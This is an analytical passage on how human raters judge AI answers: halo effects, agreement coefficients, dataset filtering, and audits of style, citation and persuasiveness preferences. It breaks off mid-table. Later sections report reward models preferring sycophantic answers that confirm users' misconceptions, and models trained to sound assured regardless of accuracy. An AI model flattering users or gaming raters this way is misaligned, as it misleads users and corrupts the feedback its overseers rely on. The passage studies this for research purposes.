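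Helpfulness and correctness ought to be related, because a false answer to a factual question isn't much help. Researchers call this kind of overlap between scores true halo, and they call the part that comes from the rater illusory halo. According to Eckes and Jin (2022), common statistics for detecting halo are the average correlation between criteria and the spread of one person's scores across them. Both kinds of halo raise the correlation and narrow the spread, so the correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 could come from either.

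Processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in, also affects the truth judgement directly, because people treat that feeling as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, review its best-known consequence, that people rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. A meta-analysis they cite puts the average effect at about half a standard deviation. In their first experiment, 51 people read trivia statements and a week later rated the truth of those statements, mixed with new ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. The familiar statements averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76. The second encounter with a statement raised belief most, and each further one added less.

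Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people already knew, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal, and in statements from a source that the experimenters had called unreliable. Without any repetition, people also rate a statement as truer when the print is easy to read or the speech is easy to understand.

Raters who compare several answers may be subject to the same effect. If three of four answers name Luganville as Vanuatu's capital, a rater who reads them all has read the false claim three times before scoring anything. The effect appears within minutes, though nobody in these studies compared answers from a language model. But when a single newspaper article repeated a claim several times, readers took the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, which made them believe the claim less.

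People learn to rely on fluency because true statements are often easier to take in. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones sound assured. An assured answer is then correct two times in three, so a rater who trusts the tone does better than chance. Now suppose that developers train the model on ratings that relied on tone, until every answer sounds assured. Tone no longer helps to identify correct answers, and an assured answer is correct only half the time, but a rater with the old habit still puts the chance at two in three.

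Raters could avoid these problems by checking each answer, but ExpertQA's experts spent nearly 14 minutes per answer, and a rater paid by the item would lose money by taking that long.

### How far truth persuades without help

There is also good evidence that true messages have an advantage. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,607 people in total, using messages written by people and by language models. Participants wrote and evaluated persuasive messages in two experiments and attention-grabbing messages in the other two. Messages meant to be true persuaded people more than messages meant to be false. Persuasion depended mainly on how true a message seemed, while people's willingness to pass it on depended more on positive emotion and social engagement.

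If people mostly go by what seems true, a convincingness score tells us a lot about how true an answer seemed, and a high correlation between convincingness and truth ratings doesn't prove that people rated badly. But assertive wording distorted how true answers seemed to Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. Also, the false messages in Fay and colleagues' experiments came from writers who were trying to write something false. A language model usually makes its mistakes in the same style as its correct answers, and training on ratings favours the mistakes that raters failed to notice. The advantage that Fay and colleagues measured for true messages could therefore be much smaller in preference data.

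People tend to overestimate how well others can tell true stories from false ones. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos. In one they described a real news story from the *New York Times*, and in the other, after seeing a blank screen, they could make a story up. They earned $10 if a viewer believed them. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers believed 56% and 52%. Since half the videos were true, viewers judged correctly about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

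The students' belief that truth is convincing also affected what they did. In a further experiment, 276 students chose which kind of video to record. When a false video paid double only if a viewer believed it, 67% chose to tell the truth. When it paid double whether or not anyone believed it, only 19% did. A rubric designer who expects accurate answers to score higher on convincingness may be making the same mistake. The comparison has limits, because a viewer watching a stranger describe the news has little to judge by except manner. Viewers spent a median of 37.5 seconds on each video, and Gneezy and Serra-Garcia infer from the viewers' poor results that they didn't look anything up.

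Raters who have more information to judge from can be much better at keeping qualities apart. For ProofRank, a benchmark for the quality of mathematical proofs, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Not All Proofs Are Equal*, 2026) had people compare pairs of proofs on conciseness, ease of computation, simplicity of ideas, insight and elegance. Three of the researchers did most of the rating, and an outsider with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad rated 22 pairs. The strongest correlation they report between two criteria was 0.51, between ease of computation and elegance. The correlation between insight and simplicity of ideas was only 0.28, and conciseness was almost unrelated to the other criteria.

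In one pair, two raters compared a longer and a shorter proof for a problem about placing as many rooks as possible on a large board without any rook attacking four others. Both called the longer proof more verbose, but also more elegant and more insightful. They judged the shorter proof harder to follow and heavier on computation. If they had rated by general impression, they would have favored the same proof on all five qualities.

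However, truth was not among the five criteria, because the benchmark compares only proofs that have already passed a correctness check. The raters were few, and three of them had worked together on the project. They also agreed poorly on conciseness, because they noticed different kinds of padding. Their agreement was 58%, on a scale where a tie against a preference scores 50%. So the study shows that trained people can separate several aspects of quality once truth is settled, but not that they can judge truth without being swayed by elegance.

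The findings are consistent with each other if raters rely on style mainly when they have nothing better to judge by. A mathematician comparing proofs has all the material on the page and the training to follow it. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to look elsewhere to check most facts, and the people watching the videos had almost nothing to check. Clumsy inventions are also easier to doubt than plausible errors. If this explanation is right, style should affect truth ratings less when raters have evidence and time, and more when the errors are plausible. Each of these studies covers only part of a direct test, which would vary truth and assertiveness separately and give half the raters sources and enough time to use them.

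### Separating the scores

One remedy for the halo effect is to have different people score different criteria. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers compared six groups of raters marking students' expository writing in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*. Four groups each scored a single criterion, a fifth scored several, and a sixth gave one overall score. The results suggested illusory halo when one rater gave several scores. They also suggested that the scores reflected at most two distinguishable qualities, which is a reason to keep lists of criteria short.

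The same approach seems to work for AI graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that the halo effect fell by half when models scored each criterion of an essay in a separate request.

Using separate human raters for each criterion costs more as criteria are added, because each new rater has to read the whole answer. A project can save money by separating only truth from everything else. But the truth raters still read the assertive prose, and it can sway them. Hosking and colleagues used different people to mark errors and to rate overall quality, and assertiveness still distorted the error marks. Separate groups help prevent one score from influencing another, but they do much less to prevent fluent text from influencing judgements of truth.

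Warning raters takes far less work. In a second study, Jansen and colleagues told trainee teachers how spelling errors distort judgement, and those teachers then marked with less bias. Spelling is an easy case, though, because a marker can see the errors and deliberately ignore them. A rater who knows that confident answers seem truer still has to work out whether a particular answer is true.

Asking about truth before style is also easy, and HelpSteer3-Preference does this, but the order may matter less than designers hope. In a small trial with novice markers of second-language essays, reversing the order of the criteria left the halo effect about as large, and only a random order reduced it.

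A stricter version is to check truth first and compare style only among the answers that pass. Petrov and colleagues tested what happens without that step by repeating their comparisons with incorrect proofs included, using an AI grader for the criteria that needed one. The five most accurate models' ratings for conciseness, ease of computation, simplicity of ideas and variety of methods fell in 18 of 20 cases. Some weaker models' ratings rose a great deal, because a wrong proof can be short and simple when it skips the hard part. Filtering prevents wrong answers from earning points for style, but it is only as reliable as the truth check.

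### Giving raters something to check against

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online participants to fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Each sentence had a gold label from high-quality human raters. With web search but no AI help, participants gave the right verdict 75.1% of the time and checked about 25 sentences an hour. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

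The fact-checker produced search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning about each claim, a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers showed different combinations of these to different groups of raters and looked closely at 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict were 84 to 86% accurate when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, despite several warnings that the material might mislead them. An AI explanation is itself a persuasive text, so adding one to the rating screen can make truth ratings depend on persuasiveness again.

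Raters did better when they saw search results and quotations without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. When the fact-checker was right, raters with this material scored 79.3%, against 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference too small to count as an improvement. Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to come from seeing the relevant passage.

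Jain and colleagues then accepted the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and sent the 280 doubtful sentences to people. Accuracy over the whole set was 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations. This method spares people most of the checking, but it requires a fact-checker whose confidence scores are trustworthy.

The experiments measured accuracy but did not vary how convincing the sentences were. A rater who gets more verdicts right must be relying less on some misleading cues, but assertiveness may not be the main one.

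More time might help raters like those whom trained models misled within a three-minute limit, but the evidence is indirect. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, participants from the same pool had more practice and reached 82.7% accuracy without help. They worked more slowly, averaging 13 sentences an hour across that round's experiments. The researchers did not set the pace, so practice, patience or a change in who took part could explain the gain. By then the quotations no longer improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence score lowered accuracy. A project that gives its raters AI help should therefore test that help again as they gain experience.

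In the first round, taking the majority verdict of five or six raters per item raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from one rater to the next, but it makes a mistake that most raters share more likely to become the final verdict. If seven in ten raters would independently choose the confident Luganville answer, a majority of five raters will choose it 84% of the time.

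Experts are less likely to need style as a guide. Hosking and colleagues suggest a trained and well-motivated pool of raters as a partial remedy, and *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives an idea of how much time this takes. Its 48 evaluators, all with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs in their own fields. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The scale gives 0.25 to a proof with a basic failure of logic and 0.9 to one with a lapse in exposition, so good writing can't make up for a broken argument if the grader applies the scale properly. Graders also had to mark where each error occurred, which is a useful rule for any truth question because it requires them to find a specific error rather than rely on a vague sense of unease.

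A cheaper way to reduce the influence of style is to take the claims out of the answer and rate them one at a time. This should remove much of the persuasive framing, since "Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu" reads the same whether the original began with "I'm sure" or "maybe". For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two of the researchers, with access to the web, labelled every claim in a sample of biographies written by language models. They agreed on only 88% of the 109 claims from the English biographies. The study did not compare these labels with ratings of whole answers, so how much rating claims separately reduces the influence of style is still unmeasured.

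## Measuring agreement on each criterion

The two researchers who labelled claims for *Truth in Contrast* agreed on 88% of them. A raw percentage is hard to interpret because even raters who guess agree some of the time. Researchers therefore usually report an agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance. Coefficients differ in how they define chance agreement, so the same ratings can look mediocre by one and excellent by another.

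### Three coefficients

Cohen's kappa compares two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge whether 100 answers are true. Both say "true" for 85 answers and "false" for 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater saying "true" for five of them. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater says "true" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

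For scores on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 4, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one, so the method penalizes near misses only lightly. Suppose one rater gives five answers the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 1, 0, 3, 2 and 4. They match on one answer in five, as often as chance would predict, so ordinary kappa is 0. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.80 because the other four pairs of scores differ by only one point.

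Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even if some skipped answers. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but uses a different formula for chance agreement. With two possible verdicts, the formula in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* reduces to 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of all ratings that say "true". In the example, chance agreement is 0.18 instead of 0.82, and AC1 is 0.88.

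| 100 answers, two raters | Both "true" | Both "false" | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most answers true | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Half the answers true | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Medical researchers call the low kappa in the first row the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a coefficient such as AC1 when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, as true answers often will with current models. For truth ratings, though, the low kappa may be the more useful warning. Of the 15 answers that at least one rater called false, the two raters agreed on only 5. That is poor agreement for anyone trying to find errors, and the AC1 of 0.88 does not reflect it.

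The choice of coefficient can change which pair of raters appears to agree most. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* gives figures for four pairs of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, who agreed in 88 to 100% of cases. One pair scored .600 by kappa and .840 by AC1, while another scored .737 and .820, so the two coefficients rank these pairs in opposite order. Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial", which Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, don't carry over to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. The AC1 of 0.64 that Hosking and colleagues reported for factual errors therefore can't be ranked against the weighted kappa for correctness in HelpSteer2.

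### How agreement rose in HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2 with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa. They chose Cohen's version because few of their roughly 1,000 raters had scored the same sets of answers. They published kappa for each criterion at three stages.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
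| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Several changes contributed to the first rise. The researchers and their vendor clarified the guidelines, for example on whether raters should consider earlier turns of the conversation when scoring coherence. If three raters' helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the project kept the three ratings that agreed best. Reviewers checked every rating at least twice, and the vendor removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart. Overall, they and the vendor excluded about half of all ratings.

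Clearer guidelines can improve ratings, but keeping only the closest three ratings raises agreement regardless of their quality. If five raters each tossed a coin to decide whether an answer is true, at least three would always match, so keeping those three would give every answer a unanimous verdict, and kappa would be 1. HelpSteer2's selection was much milder, since its average of 3.41 raters per answer implies that only about a fifth of the answers had five.

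In HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering the data raised measured agreement without any change to the raters, guidelines or answers. Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose ratings averaged out to no preference.

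The low kappa for coherence has a different explanation, which is that the answers themselves differed less in coherence than in correctness. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, against 1.27 for correctness. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that kappa tends to be higher when raters use all the categories about equally often. By a rough calculation from the published figures, two raters' coherence scores were about as far apart, in points, as their correctness scores. These figures therefore don't show that clarity is more subjective than truth.

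### What filtering may remove

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed HelpSteer2 with the high-disagreement samples put back. It treated the difference between a rater's helpfulness scores for the two answers in a pair as that rater's preference. Kappa for these preferences was 0.389. In 24% of pairs, raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had a clear preference.

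The researchers then examined a sample of these pairs to find out why people disagreed, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length contributed to the disagreement in 44% of them, format in 32%, and an ambiguous request in 22%. Discarding such pairs probably does little harm to a truth rating. But 24% involved errors, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant. In one example, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory, and one answer gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers rather than finding generators. A rater who didn't know the mathematics could easily mistake this for an expert's reply.

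A rule that keeps the closest ratings is dangerous in such cases. Suppose five people rate the Luganville answer from earlier, and each has a 30% chance of knowing that it is wrong. About 67% of the time, one or two of them will know, and the rule will discard their ratings. On a question of fact, unlike a question of taste, an outlier may be the only person who checked. Projects would do better to send a lone low truth rating to an expert and to publish kappa from both before and after filtering.

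Filtering is still reasonable, because some outliers come from people who misread or rushed. When Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on several datasets, it scored 88.8% on RewardBench with HelpSteer2 and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had one rating per answer. HelpSteer2 also had better answers and different prompts, so filtering can't explain the whole difference.

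### Why correctness and helpfulness move together

Raters can agree closely on every criterion without distinguishing the criteria from one another. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the earlier *HELPSTEER* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.635 to 0.498. HelpSteer2 suggests that once nearly every answer is coherent, factual accuracy matters more in deciding which answers are helpful.

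This is plausible, but part of the rise may be purely statistical. Scores were more spread out in HelpSteer2, and a wider spread raises a correlation. If helpfulness had scattered around correctness by the same amount in both datasets, the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.92. HelpSteer2 also averages several ratings per answer, which removes some random noise. Its correctness criterion includes completeness, so it overlaps with helpfulness.

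A halo effect would produce the same result, since raters who liked an answer would mark it both helpful and correct. Some evidence suggests that raters' errors on the two criteria were correlated. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of three ratings with agreement of about 0.79 has a reliability of roughly 0.92. If errors on the two criteria were independent, the correlation between two such averages could not exceed 0.92, but it did. Shared errors can also arise without a halo effect. A rater who mistakenly believes that Luganville is the capital will call the answer correct and, for that reason, helpful.

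Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found a similar pattern in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and give an overall preference. They took 2,707 cases in which the rater's own scores and the average of the other three raters' scores each had a winner, meaning an answer that was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The winner differed from the rater's overall preference in 0.6% of cases using the rater's own scores and in 28.8% using the other raters' average. The gap was about the same size when they used a single other rater's scores instead of the average.

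Raters were highly consistent with themselves but much less consistent with each other. They may have chosen a favourite first and fitted the criterion scores to it, or held different views about the criteria and combined them sensibly. Pan and colleagues did not set out to test for halo, and their result fits both explanations.

A raw correlation mixes any halo effect with real overlap between the criteria, so Sunkavalli measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model had accounted for each essay's quality and each grader's severity. Even this measure depends heavily on which scores the model is fitted to. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when he fitted the model to their scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when he fitted it to human and AI scores together.

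A simple first check is to correlate one rater's correctness scores with a different rater's helpfulness scores for the same answers, using the individual ratings that Zhang and colleagues released for HelpSteer2. If this correlation is much lower than the one between a single rater's correctness and helpfulness scores, something about the rater is linking the two scores. The link could still come from a sincere mistake about the facts, and the check would miss any bias that all the raters share.

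Distinguishing between the explanations requires an experiment with answers whose truth is known. Researchers would edit some answers to introduce a factual error without changing the style, and edit others to sound more confident without changing the facts. Some raters would score only correctness, some only helpfulness, and some both. If the HelpSteer2 researchers are right, factual errors should lower both scores, and a more confident style should leave correctness scores unchanged. If a confident style raises correctness scores even among raters who score only correctness, the style is distorting their judgement of truth. If it raises correctness scores more among raters who score both criteria, the extra increase is the halo effect.

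### Agreement on convincingness

Agreement on how convincing a text is can be very low. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 192 debates on British politics between 22 debaters (13 students and nine versions of language models). Seven crowdworkers judged each of 1,386 pairs of four-turn excerpts, choosing the more persuasive speaker or calling the two equal. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188 for persuasiveness and 0.04 for the raters' confidence in their choices. The confidence figure is hard to interpret because people have little reason to feel equally sure, and because the researchers used the nominal form of alpha, which treats neighbouring steps on the five-point confidence scale as complete disagreement.

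Yet the overall ranking of the debaters was stable. The researchers made separate rankings for men and women, for age groups and for people of different political leanings, and compared each with the ranking from all the raters. Alpha was above 0.9 for every group except people over 70, for whom it was 0.776. These figures somewhat overstate the stability, because each group's judgments also went into the overall ranking.

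The two results are compatible because Robinson and colleagues had many judgments, 42 for each pair of debaters. Suppose 60% of readers find one debater more persuasive than another. Two readers will then make the same choice only 52% of the time, barely above chance, but a majority vote among 41 readers will pick the favourite about 90% of the time. With three readers, that falls to 65%. Preference data usually have only a few raters per pair of answers, so low agreement makes them much less reliable than a ranking of whole models.

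Raters sometimes agree about persuasiveness. For *I understand your perspective* (2025), Dönmez and Falenska took 100 posts from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. For each post, three crowdworkers compared a human comment that had changed the poster's view with a reply from GPT-3.5. Their agreement on which was more likely to change the poster's view had an alpha of 0.79, and the majority chose GPT-3.5 in 83% of cases. One obvious difference was that nearly all the GPT-3.5 replies expressed trust in the poster, often in phrases like the one in the paper's title, while few of the human comments did. Agreement on persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on what raters are comparing. The agreement here is also weak evidence about belief shift, because the human comments had changed the actual posters' views and nobody had tried the GPT-3.5 replies on them.

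### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Raters can agree perfectly about which answers are true and still be wrong about many of them. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong. Two raters both accept all 60 correct answers and the same 26 polished wrong ones, and both reject the other 14. Their kappa is 1 because they agree on every answer, but their false positive rate is 65% (26 of 40).

A second pair of raters is more careful. Each wrongly rejects 5 correct answers and wrongly accepts 5 incorrect ones, but their mistakes are on different answers, so they disagree on 20 answers and their kappa is only 0.58. Yet each has a false positive rate of 12.5% and judges 90 answers correctly, compared with 74 for each of the raters who always agreed. A project that selected raters by agreement would choose the less accurate pair. Persuasive errors make this more likely because they tend to mislead different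 raters in the same way.

Repeating an AI grader's ratings doesn't ensure that they agree with human ratings. Sunkavalli had AI graders score the same essays several times and found that one or two scores were enough for a highly repeatable result. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best AI grader's scores were further from a trained human rater's scores than a second trained human's were.

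Finding such errors requires gold labels, which can also be wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined answers from EVOUNA, a question-answering dataset in which answers are marked correct or incorrect by comparison with a reference list. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers, with a kappa of 0.74. They disagreed on 44, which a third person settled. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in the dataset were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were not. In a separate pilot, requiring an exact match with a reference answer rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some correct answers were worded differently from the reference, and some references were incomplete or partly wrong.

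Errors that mostly go in the same direction can change a decision. The pilot compared ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. The chosen adjustments looked better than the unadjusted confidence when scored by exact match, but were worse when scored by human labels. In a follow-up with new questions, the difference by human labels was smaller and could have been due to chance.

A faulty answer key also distorts the false positive rate. If 12 of the 40 "wrong" answers in the earlier example were really correct, the two raters who always agreed were right to accept them. That leaves 28 wrong answers, of which they accepted 14, so their false positive rate was 50% instead of 65%. To guard against this, an expert can recheck the answers that the raters accepted and the key rejected, of which there are only 26 in the example.

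## Checking a dataset for an unstated reward for persuasiveness

Even perfect agreement can't reveal a taste for polish that all the raters share. To find one, an auditor has to compare the raters' choices with the answers themselves. A full audit of a finished dataset, or of a reward model trained on it, has four steps:

1. Get gold labels for a sample of pairs and count how often raters chose the true answer.
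2. Repeat the count for the pairs in which the truer answer is the less convincing one.
3. Run a regression to estimate how much truth, length, assertiveness and other features counted in the choices.
4. Rewrite answers so that two versions differ in one feature only, such as assertiveness, length or citations, and compare their scores.

### A small audit

Suppose an auditor draws 200 pairs, each with one true and one false answer. In 150 of them the true answer is also the more polished one. In the other 50, truth and polish conflict, as they do in the Vanuatu pair, where the assured answer is wrong. Two teams of raters judge all 200 pairs, with these invented results:

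| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the true answer, 150 pairs without conflict | 141 (94%) | 117 (78%) |
| Chose the true answer, 50 pairs with conflict | 15 (30%) | 39 (78%) |
| Chose the true answer, all 200 pairs | 156 (78%) | 156 (78%) |
| Chose the more polished answer, all 200 pairs | 176 (88%) | 128 (64%) |

An overall accuracy of 78% is only three points higher than someone would score by always picking the more polished answer. The teams differ on the conflict pairs. Team 1 chose the false answer in 35 of the 50, while Team 2 made mistakes at the same rate whether or not the true answer was the more polished one. The rarer conflict pairs are, the harder it is to detect the problem from overall accuracy. If they made up only 5% of a dataset, a rater who chose by polish alone would score 95%.

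Fifty pairs are enough to detect a failure as large as Team 1's. The 95% confidence interval around its 30% runs from about 19% to 44%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Fifty pairs are too few, however, to distinguish an accuracy of 70% from one of 80%. An auditor who can't find enough conflict pairs can make some by writing answers with deliberate flaws. Wu and Aji did this in *Style Over Substance* and had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare the answers.

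Gold labels show that Team 1 chose false answers, but not why. The polished false answers may also have contained subtler errors, which would have fooled raters in any style. Gold labels exist only for questions that have a right answer. The published audits of real votes either don't assess truth or have a language model judge it, so they are more informative about style than about how often false answers win.

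### Estimating the weight of each feature

The regression starts from the Bradley-Terry model and replaces the gap between two reward scores with a weighted sum:

log-odds of choosing A over B = w₁ × (difference in truth) + w₂ × (difference in length) + w₃ × (difference in assertiveness) + …

Each weight estimates how much a feature counts when the others are equal. In the small audit, where each difference is either +1 or −1, Team 1's choices give a weight of 0.95 for truth and 1.80 for polish. Team 2's choices give 1.27 for truth and 0 for polish.

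If the auditor has no gold labels and leaves truth out of the regression, Team 2 appears to favour polish, with a weight of 0.58, because it chose the more polished answer in 128 pairs. But it was choosing true answers, which were usually the more polished ones. A style effect in a regression therefore does not by itself show that raters are biased towards style. Poor truth labels cause a milder version of the same problem, because the regression assigns some of truth's weight to features that correlate with it.

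Team 2's ratings could still bias a reward model. If the model can't judge truth, polish would be a useful predictor, because the polished answer wins 64% of the time. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the raters' choices. In Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, they found that answers emphasising environmental sustainability won far less often. The raters were apparently marking down an irrelevant theme, but a reward model might also penalise sustainability in conversations where it matters.

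### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied such a regression to Chatbot Arena, which the LMSYS group ran. The regression gave each language model a term for its general strength and added four style features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature was the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so that 20 tokens against 40 counted for much more than 500 against 520. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

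Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other three weights exceeded 0.031. An extra unit of length on the normalised scale would raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%. When the regression controlled for style, the first-place model kept its rank, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The small weights for formatting need careful interpretation. Long answers tend to contain more lists, and a regression can't reliably separate the effects of features that usually occur together. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

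The bigger limitation is that nobody recorded whether each answer was true. LMSYS warns that length and quality may have a common cause, such as a worked explanation of a reasoning problem. Controlling for length would then take credit away from a model for showing its working. The style-controlled ranking helps show which models depend on length and formatting, but it doesn't rank them by accuracy.

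Arena, as the site is now called, later added emoji and tone to the controls. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking a chatbot to "roast" them, in which case the negative tone is part of the request.

Style weights also change with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

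### Votes for citations

Search models cite web pages, which lets voters check an answer and gives models another way to look reliable. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes on such models. Voters tended to prefer longer answers (weight 0.334) and answers with more citations (weight 0.209). For simple factual questions, the weight for length was less than half as large.

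The researchers then had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost the same, 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect, possibly only because there were too few of them. In the irrelevant cases, models had invented connections, cited loosely related pages or drifted slightly from what the source said.

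Miroyan and colleagues suggest that voters reward the mere presence of links, but they call their analysis purely correlational. An answer that covers more ground makes more claims and so tends to have more citations of every kind, and voters may have been rewarding the coverage. Still, if many voters had opened the links, supporting citations should have done noticeably better than irrelevant ones. A cleaner test would show voters the same answer with either a supporting link or an irrelevant one.

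### Finding preferences without a list

Movva and colleagues used a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. This method can find features that an auditor working from a preset list would miss. They trained one autoencoder for each of seven datasets. Each learned 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described the features in words, and a regression estimated each one's effect on an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

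Raters seem to reward assertiveness in some datasets but not in others. In HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often. But in PRISM, where people were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects, answers that asserted definitive opinions won 8 points less often.

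The HH-RLHF result is ambiguous because the feature covers both honest doubt and dodging the question. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because their method was unlikely to detect correctness. Their results therefore can't show how often raters preferred a confident falsehood.

Their method does let an auditor check, before anyone collects ratings, whether the paired answers differ in the feature at all. If both answers in every pair are equally assertive, the ratings can't reveal a preference about assertiveness. An auditor who finds no effect should rule this out before concluding that the raters don't care about the feature.

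### Agreement with the user

Researchers have studied agreement with the user more than most other ways an answer can seem convincing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

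Sharma and colleagues also built their own conflict pairs. In each, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and one answer corrected it while the other argued convincingly that the user was right. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the convincing false answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers with no internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

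These tests were severe because a reward model had picked each false answer as the best of 4,096 drafts, so the percentages don't show how often such answers win in ordinary data. In another test, Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth. For roughly half of these misconceptions, a true answer was available but the reward model selected a sycophantic one.

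The regression also did not separate agreement with users who were right, which is no fault, from agreement with users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this difference in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid, then scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it).

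| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap, in points | Agreed more, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
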